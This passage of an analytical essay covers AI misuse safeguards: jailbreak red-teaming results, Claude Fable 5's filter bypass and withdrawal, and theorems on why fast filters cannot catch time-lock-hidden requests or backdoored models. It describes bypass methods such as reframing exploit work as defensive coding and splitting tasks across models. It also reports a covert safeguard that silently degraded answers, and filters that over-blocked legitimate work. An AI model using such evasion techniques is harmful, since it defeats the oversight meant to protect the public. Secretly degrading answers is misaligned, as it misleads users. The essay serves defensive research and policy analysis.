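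Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

The newer designs are probably better than the old pair, but the counts are too small to rank them against one another. At the old pair's rate, the 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems would have exposed about 19 high-risk vulnerabilities, and they exposed eight. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would expose one or two, and the final system had one. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds, which makes the results harder to compare.

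The fall in cost is much more certain. If the old pair added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the classifiers in the 2025 paper did, the final system adds less than 1%. Cost is no longer a plausible reason for a developer not to run such a filter.

### Whom the filter refuses

Over 10 million harmless exchanges, a rate of 0.38% blocks 38,000 and a rate of 0.05% blocks 5,000.

The comparison slightly overstates the progress. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their own version of the old pair refused 0.073%, which would be 7,300 exchanges. The cascade would have blocked 3,600, fewer than the final system. Anthropic measured the final system's 0.05% on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025.

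Suppose 100 truly dangerous exchanges are added to the same 10 million user exchanges, and the filter catches all of them. It would block 5,100 exchanges, 98% of them innocent. That may be acceptable if it stops a weapon. But a flag alone is poor evidence against the person who triggered it, and a company that banned or reported people on that basis would mostly be punishing the innocent.

The 5,000 are not a random selection of users either, because false positives in Sharma and colleagues' tests rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A toxicologist could trigger the filter regularly, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may never do so. Toxicologists are also among the people a model that is good at chemistry could help most.

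### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute has worked with most of the leading developers to attack their systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they got with these jailbreaks were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

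However, the time needed to find a jailbreak has increased a great deal. The report compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a jailbreak that nobody had used before, which took more than seven hours to find, about 40 times as long.

Seven hours is still only a working day for a specialist. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would need far longer, and it argues for safeguards mainly because they delay misuse. If the newest models are hard to misuse for a year or two, governments and hospitals have some time to prepare before weaker or unprotected models catch up.

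The improvement is also uneven. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers (Davies, 2025), one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training, not to models becoming more intelligent. Data from a public attack competition fit this explanation, since a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

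A filter built for one subject would make a model much more resistant to attacks on that subject than on others, since a biology classifier doesn't block fraud. Companies can also aim safety training at one subject, so a large gap between subjects is only weak evidence that a filter caused it.

More capable models can be easier to attack, because they may be able to interpret prompts in languages and codes that a weaker guardrail can't. This gap could widen each time a developer upgrades the main model but keeps the old guardrail.

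### What a jailbreak costs

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the cost of breaking each of four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and another 500 built by an experienced red-teamer. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

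Each area had 72 requests. To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on eight of them. If a combination worked on at least half, they tried it on another 24, and if it passed that round too, they ran it on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
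|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 in at least one area. Finding one for cyberattacks cost about $24. These counts are probably too low, because the automatic grader missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a sample checked by people.

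Even the weaker models had learned something about safety. On the chemical and explosives requests, where experts had disagreed about some of the wording, every model recognised almost every request as harmful and declined it when the researchers asked plainly, and the differences between models appeared under attack. Grok also showed the patchiness that Davies describes. Moving from version 4.3 to 4.5 eliminated all ten of the biological jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had produced, while the number of jailbreaks in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose.

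FAR.AI found no jailbreak. The $14,000 figure is its estimate of how much an attacker would probably have to spend on the same kind of search before finding one, if one exists. When 1,000 random trials all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by a standard rule of thumb. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could work. That many would be surprising, but the test can't rule it out.

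The estimate also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software and uses fixed prompts. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust the attack based on the model's responses because they were too expensive to run on this scale, although they can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems. An attacker who cares about only one model and a few questions could afford them. And $14,000 isn't much money for a terrorist group, let alone a government.

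Even with those caveats, the spread from $58 to more than $14,000 is striking, because the models faced the same attacks in the same month. The two strongest models came from developers that had spent more than a year building several layers of defence. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on this kind of attack for a decade, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending AI against misuse. Timm and colleagues still advise against relying on filters that read only text, because attackers can often get past them with disguised or indirect wording. They recommend adding monitors that read the model's reasoning and its internal activity.

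Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against newer models. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did worse, at 5.7% on chemical and 6.2% on biological weapons. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at 1.4% would give about an even chance of at least one success. That isn't comparable with FAR.AI's result, because a single success is much less than a universal jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale that month that would help distinguish such findings. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

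Persistence may be enough to get past guardrails where the special classifiers don't apply. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and attacks on infrastructure. All four refused at first but gave usable information within 12 hours, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026).

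### Which layer stopped the attack?

These outside tests all attack a complete system through the same interface customers use. When Claude Fable 5 refuses a request for a nerve agent, the refusal may come from a classifier or from the model itself, and FAR.AI's score is the same either way. FAR.AI's result is therefore good evidence that filters and training together can resist common attacks, but not of how well either would do alone.

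Comparing closed and open-weight models doesn't settle whether filters can substitute for safety training, because the two groups also differ in how their developers trained them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models without any separate safety classifier. Those conditions are realistic, because a determined attacker would encounter each group that way. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, failed 98% to 100% of the time, but its training may have been weaker than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

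To measure how much protection comes from external filters and how much from safety training, testers have to switch one off and repeat the same attacks. For a closed model, only the developer can easily do that, as Sharma and colleagues did at Anthropic.

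## What did the release of Claude Fable 5 show?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic came close to removing one layer of protection from a real product, though only for selected customers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and therefore the same safety training. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model, and released Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing with the cybersecurity filters lifted.

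In April Anthropic considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release of a model this capable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company changed its mind in under three months. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to the version it held back in April, or somewhat stronger, so the model had not become less dangerous. It was mainly the filters that had improved, and most of the difference in public risk between the two products depends on them. Anthropic also relies on safety training, controls over who gets access, and later analysis of how people used the model. For that analysis, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers.

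### What happens when the filter fires

The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

With this fallback, a user whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets a decent answer, so Anthropic could make the filter stricter than if it simply refused flagged requests. The fallback also limits the damage a harmful request can do, since Opus 4.8 is much worse at hacking than Fable 5.

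In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody in those tests tried to evade them. Participants in a bug bounty did try to evade them, but found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much harm.

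### The safety margin

The filters also blocked many harmless requests, as Anthropic intended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin catches more of the harmful requests that the classifier misjudges and also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the really dangerous ones score 70 or more. If it blocks at 70, a disguise that takes 20 points off any request will get a request that scores 80 through. If it blocks at 40, the same disguise lowers that request to 60, which is still blocked. The disguise then works only for requests that originally scored between 40 and 60, and few of those are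 much use to an attacker.

Real disguises don't subtract a fixed number of points, and a universal jailbreak would subtract far more than 20. But the example shows why getting past the filter can mean very different things. Anthropic believed that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June had reached only the margin or a little beyond it.

### Four kinds of cyber request

After the model's return, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish. It defined an exploit as code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't.

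| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as the safety margin |
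| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The middle rows are hard to classify. A bank that hires someone to break into its payment system wants that person to get in, gain more privileges, and move from one machine to the next, as a thief would. The difference is a signed contract with the bank, which the classifier has no access to. Defenders regularly use even some of the prohibited items, such as techniques for avoiding detection, but Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers far more.

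The table splits finding flaws into two rows, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. This is a sensible measure of how much an attacker gains, but it is difficult for a filter to apply because the request doesn't contain that information. The classifier has to predict how hard a flaw will be to find before anyone has found it, and the correct prediction can change when a competitor releases a better model.

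### Nineteen days offline

Researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 refused some security work but did it when they presented it as ordinary defensive programming. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The report reached the US government. On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

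More than a hundred security experts signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted, according to Techzine. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, for a set of US organisations it had approved, while the public waited for a better filter. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

That filter was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique, so the 99% figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a different one.

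### How serious was the bypass?

The officials' alarm was understandable. Anthropic had spent two months explaining that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards. It then released one, relying on its safeguards, and within three days a large technology company had found a way around them. If the filters were all that separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, a way around them could look like a public release of Mythos 5. The programmer Willison (2026) blames months of talk about uniquely dangerous hacking models for the reaction of non-technical decision-makers.

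Others doubted that this was the whole explanation. Senator Mark Warner said the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", according to CyberScoop. The controls were also an odd match for the danger because they sorted users by nationality, while an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing special. When it gave the same material to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they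 were extraordinarily strong.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped set up some of the first bug bounties, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked took several manual steps. She considered this the ordinary defensive cycle of finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes.

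The code that Anthropic describes as a demonstration of an exploit may be much the same as what Moussouris describes as a test script. A good test of a repair has to try to trigger the flaw, and code that can trigger a flaw is at least the beginning of an exploit. Both descriptions are honest, and a filter could not distinguish between them from the code alone.

The defence is convincing about what the researchers obtained, but less conclusive about what they could have obtained. Weaker models can find known and planted flaws, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same approach would have worked on a flaw that only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic wanted its product back, and Moussouris was commenting on a document that few others could check. Still, it looks like a mistake to take a model away from all its users over something Haiku 4.5 could also do.

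Moussouris also argued that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse at defence. The first claim was too strong, at least for the reported technique, but the second was right. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". It sends those requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's separate safeguards intervened, the new classifier inconvenienced programmers without keeping much from an attacker. In July Moussouris was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

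### What the filters cost users

At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure counts every fallback, including correct ones, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions disrupted by mistake.

The filters affected some subjects much more than others, which an average over all sessions doesn't show. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports two independent measurements. Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before launch, saw it fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. In practice, biologists who used Fable 5 were paying more for answers from Opus 4.8.

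Users at least knew when this happened. A further safeguard, aimed at people using Claude to develop competing AI models, was originally invisible. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it on 10 June. The system would make Fable 5's answers less effective instead of falling back to another model. It would do this by rewriting the prompt, adding a "steering vector" (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in some direction), or doing a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

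The safeguard was expected to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but a hidden safeguard has drawbacks that a visible one lacks. A programmer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the problem was too hard for the model or the system deliberately weakened the answer. Every user therefore has some reason to wonder about every bad answer. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, so the developer loses complaints that would help correct the filter.

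Anthropic almost immediately replaced the hidden version with an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. The change appears in a list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Fable 5. The list is dated 11 June, one day after Willison's post and one day before the export controls.

The biology filter took longer to improve. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because its tests showed that the model could give someone trying to make biological weapons capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Dangerous biology is hard to separate from useful biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin,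 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of allowed and forbidden content, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier on new examples. The number of biology requests sent to a weaker model then fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology mostly went through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug research.

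Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the filter still catches what it should, and the announcement is vague about whether it does. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The speed of the improvement suggests that much of the original over-blocking came from haste. Anthropic acknowledges this, saying that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

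### Grading a jailbreak

The June dispute was partly about a word. "Jailbreak" covers both a trick that gets a mildly restricted answer and one that unlocks everything, and neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to tell them apart. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

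- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different attacks it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in very widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy and well known it is.

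Anthropic illustrates this with the Log4Shell flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak scores zero today, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's bypass would probably also have scored zero. A company deserves some suspicion when it designs a scale just after an embarrassing incident and the incident scores close to zero. But measuring the gain over existing tools is the right way to decide whether to withdraw a product, because withdrawing it can't remove abilities that everyone else still offers. The drawback is that whenever a company releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models score as less severe, even though attackers as a whole have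 become more capable.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and faster warning of serious jailbreaks. Once it had confirmed one of the most severe jailbreaks, it would begin countermeasures immediately. The severity scale would have been useful on 12 June, when officials had to decide how serious a bypass was without one.

### What later versions changed

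Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, can look for flaws in source code, which is much of what the July classifier had tried to prevent. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says it still can't write exploits, run break-in tests or search compiled programs for flaws. The new rule favours defenders of commercial software, because they have the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled program that customers receive. It doesn't favour defenders of open-source software, because anyone can read that code. A classifier can also apply this rule much more easily than it can guess what other models could find.

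Anthropic reports that its cyber filters intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session than they did under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the drop came from permitting something that had been forbidden, but the classifiers also became more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer blocks on purely defensive coding, even though Anthropic had widened the safety margin again because the model was better at hacking.

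The evidence that the filter stayed strong is better here than for the August change in biology. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against both versions, with 400 calls per task and the chance to go back and try again after a block, and found them about equally robust. Outside testers had little more success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, however, its testers produced a working exploit by dividing the job into permitted pieces and having a weaker model supply the decisive parts. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries, both dual-use.

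Gray Swan also got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws in code and sometimes to write inputs demonstrating them. Anthropic did not count this as a bypass because its policy now permits it. The model had been taken offline less than three months earlier because of a very similar result.

For Fable 5.2, in November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than for 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If this cybersecurity figure and the one for 5.1 measured the same thing, the filters would now intervene in cybersecurity about a sixth as often as on Fable 5 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The two figures come from different mixtures of products, so this is only a rough guide. People whose work the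 filters still block can apply for access to Mythos through programmes that check who they are.

### A virtual patch with no repair to follow

The July classifier was much like a virtual patch. Anthropic wrote it for one reported technique, put it in front of an unchanged model, and accepted more false positives in return for speed. Cloudflare made a similar trade when it raised its firewall's reading limit during React2Shell, and also loosened the setting later.

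But this time developers had no underlying flaw to correct. A model must recognise what is wrong with code to repair it, and Anthropic wanted to keep that ability. A different decision about what users may do replaced the emergency rule, much as a site's owner might change a firewall rule after deciding that the requests it blocked were legitimate.

We also can't tell from this case how Fable 5 would have fared without filters, because Anthropic never released it to the public that way. Mythos 5 doesn't show this either, because Anthropic and the government have vetted the organisations that use it. If those organisations do no harm, the vetting may be the reason.

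The closest evidence comes from tests in the Fable 5.1 system card, which ran the model without its production classifiers. The model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of plainly harmful requests in seven languages, with no jailbreak and no instructions from the developer. This rose to 99.5% with the standard instructions that Anthropic's chatbot adds to every conversation. The model's own training clearly provides substantial protection against people who simply ask for harmful help.

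Hacking is different because Anthropic wants approved defenders to have a model that can do it, and they use the same weights as everyone else. Training those weights to refuse would have protected the public but made Mythos much less useful to those defenders. With the cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on flaws in the Firefox browser, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual defences, but this wasn't a failure of safety training. If Anthropic had planned to release the model without filters, it would probably have trained it to refuse much more, so even an unfiltered public release of Mythos would have been an unfair test of what safety training can do.

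## Are there harms that no filter can detect?

Cloudflare, Vercel and Anthropic all patched the holes that people found in their filters, but for some models, no amount of testing and patching can produce a filter without holes. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an argument from cryptography. A filter normally uses much less compute than the model behind it, so an attacker can send a message that the model has time to decipher and the filter doesn't.

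### Messages that take time to open

An ordinary encrypted message is useless to anyone without the key. With a time-lock puzzle, anyone can find the key, but only by doing a set amount of computation. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996 as a way of sending messages to the future. The sender multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n* and picks another number, *r*. The key to the message is

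*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

In other words, start with *r* and square it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*.

If *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the key is 16. The sender knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can take a shortcut. They multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, find that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2^4 = 16.

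With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody else can find the factors in a reasonable time, so everyone else has to do the squaring. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The sender can seal a message quickly and choose *t* so that opening it takes a second or a year.

Nobody has proved that there is no faster way, though decades of experience suggest there isn't one. A large quantum computer would break this version. Cryptographers have since built others on a problem they hope will also resist quantum computers.

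### Why the filter can't tell

Ball and colleagues imagine an untrusted model that will do something harmful if it gets the right request. A filter reads each prompt first and either passes it on or rejects it. The filter's developer can train it on real data and try out prompts on the model beforehand. In use, the filter must decide from the prompt alone, in much less time than the model takes. It must also accept nearly all prompts from honest users, because otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. The theorem requires these prompts to be varied, as they surely are on any popular chatbot.

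The attacker's prompt looks like an honest one. A program that imitates honest users uses a string of random digits to choose among many possible harmless prompts. The attacker seals a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, makes the result look like random digits, and gives the program those digits instead. The program might then write a request for a poem about autumn. The digits affect its wording, but the wording looks as ordinary as it would with real random digits.

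The model in the proof recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, and answers the request inside almost exactly as it would if the attacker had asked directly. An honest user's digits almost never contain such a request, so the model writes them a poem.

The filter could also recover the digits, but they would look random. The core of the proof is that if the filter could tell the sealed digits from random ones in the time it has, it could be used to break time-lock puzzles faster than cryptographers believe possible.

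If the model runs for *t* steps, the theorem covers only filters that run for far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if ε is ½ and the model takes a million steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than a thousand. A filter with 1% of the model's running time would take 10,000 steps, so the theorem doesn't cover it. That filter still couldn't solve a puzzle that takes a million steps unless somebody found a shortcut.

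A filter has to accept honest prompts, so if it can't tell an attacker's prompts from honest ones, it has to accept the attacker's too. If it blocks one honest prompt in a thousand, it also blocks only about one in a thousand of the attacker's. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a class that Gluch taught at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) describe this as an "impossible bind".

### Secret keys and delayed harm

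In the main theorem, the attacker and the model share no secret. If they share one, the attacker can use ordinary encryption instead of a time lock, and the filter fails even if it runs for longer than the model. In a related version, the model publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt requests, but only the model can decrypt those requests. The filter also knows the published key but can't use it to decrypt them.

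These versions require a model that somebody has built to cooperate with attackers. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a plausible scenario in which a company developing a machine-learning system for a client plants a backdoor in it and sells the secret key to the highest bidder.

In the main theorem, the model opens the puzzle and then answers a harmful question, so a filter that checks answers could detect the harmful answer even though the question went undetected. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters, in which the model seals harmful content inside an innocent-looking answer and the harm happens later, when something in the outside world opens it. No efficient filter can distinguish these answers from safe ones, even if it also has access to the prompt and runs for longer than the model.

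This is the broadest of the results and the most artificial. In the proof, unlocking the answer takes exponentially longer than the model took to write it, which is too long for any criminal to wait. (A much shorter lock would be enough against a filter with a known time limit.) The paper also gives a less artificial example, a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company drop customers with certain characteristics. Detecting the harm might require understanding the company's whole market, and Ball and colleagues argue that sometimes the only way to judge an output is to carry it out. They may be right, but the same problem would limit a model's own judgement.

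They also consider filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, and show that a request hidden in the wording of a request for a poem can survive some kinds of rewriting. The proof borrows from watermarking, which hides a mark in text so that it survives editing. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden request can too. But nobody has a watermark that survives every edit, so this result is weaker than the others. A filter that restated each prompt in entirely new words might well destroy the hidden request, but it would sometimes change what honest users meant.

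### A firewall with perfect information would still fail

HTTP-Normalizer, a proxy that cleans up web requests before a firewall reads them, is a milder version of the same remedy. It works because parsing discrepancies come from the firewall's lack of information about the application behind it. Like the firewall, the guardrail in the theorem has to predict what another program will do with an input.

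The filter in the main theorem differs from a firewall because it lacks only computing time. The prompt contains everything needed to find the harmful request, and the model has no secret key. The filter would fail even if its developer knew exactly how the model works. Engineers can fix a discrepancy between a firewall and the program it protects by making both follow the same rules. To fix this problem, they would have to give the filter more computation or stop the model from acting on the harmful request.

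### Which models does this apply to?

Ordinary models don't search the wording of a poem request for sealed instructions, so somebody has to build a model that does. The theorem shows how to wrap any model in a malicious one whose harms no fast filter can detect. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the theorem doesn't cover attacks on a fixed model that its developer trained honestly.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the results much more broadly, saying they should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. Gluch told the magazine that the answer to whether people can align language models "externally without understanding how they work inside" is a resounding no. That's correct if the question is whether one filter can be guaranteed to work on every model, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic's filters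 around Anthropic's models must have holes of this kind.

Ball and colleagues have two replies to the charge that their model is contrived. One is that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. They cite Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts as programs, where thieves stole more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

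*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, gives a better reply. It argues that an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing a model's internals needs one that works whatever those internals are. A single model that defeats every fast filter is enough to show that no fast filter can do this. The argument matters for a regulator that has to police a model it doesn't trust, or for a company like Cloudflare that sells one filter for everybody's models, but much less for a developer filtering a model that it trained itself.

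Testing may not reveal which kind of model one has. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a similar result for testers who can only send prompts and read answers. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that require a secret to construct, the testers can't feasibly tell it from a safe model.

The conference version also includes experiments, in which the researchers sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to two small guardrail models. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts in each of five simple codes, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%, depending on the code, and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. These figures count all prompts that got past the filter, whether or not a model could then understand them. They are good evidence that weak filters miss disguised requests, which was already clear,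 but the theorem is about requests that don't look disguised.

In a separate attack inspired by the theory, Fairoze and colleagues (2025) hid requests in a form the model had to decode, and got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots, including Gemini and Grok. Quanta Magazine presents this as a failure of the filters around those models, while Ball and colleagues describe it as a failure of the safeguards inside them. If Ball and colleagues are right, the attack is also evidence against safety training, because the models answered the requests even after decoding them into plain language.

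That weakens the slogan about intelligence and judgement. The theorems show that an external filter that uses little compute can fail. They don't show that judgement inside the model will succeed, only that it could, because the model, unlike the filter, can read the message.

### A filter as strong as the model

The main theorem doesn't rule out a prompt filter with as much computing time as the model. It compares running times on a single prompt, not a company's budgets, so it doesn't establish Ball and colleagues' conclusion that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. A lab could, for example, spend heavily on training its model to refuse and very little on running filters.

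Another problem is that a filter as powerful as the model it checks must itself be aligned. Developers who don't know how to make a powerful model trustworthy won't know how to make a powerful filter trustworthy either. Ball and colleagues ask why developers who do know how wouldn't use the trustworthy model for the original job, instead of using it to filter another model.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could monitor AI systems that do pursue them. They accept that such a monitor would need to match the intelligence of the system it oversees. The objection that the monitor could then replace the system has some force, but similar ability doesn't make two systems interchangeable. Accountants and auditors have much the same training, and companies pay for both. A model that only has to judge may also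 be easier to make trustworthy than one that has to act, although nobody has shown this for very capable models. The bigger practical obstacle is that a filter as large as the model could roughly double the cost of every answer.

### Blocking anything odd

Refusing every strange-looking prompt would not stop the attacker in the theorem, whose prompts follow the same pattern as everyone else's. Real disguises are usually much cruder. A filter can recognize that a message is encoded and block it without decoding it, if the developer is willing to turn away honest users who paste in unusual text.

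Real disguises also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter a request in pieces and disguise the answer. When they applied the same disguises to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The model in the theorem has no such loss in performance. But the gap between 32% and 49% suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance even less.

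### Do activation probes escape?

An activation probe doesn't need the computation that the filter lacks, because it reads the results of work the model has already done. In the main theorem, the model has to solve the puzzle before it can act on the request, and by then its internal activity contains the request in readable form. The probe only has to detect whether that request is harmful.

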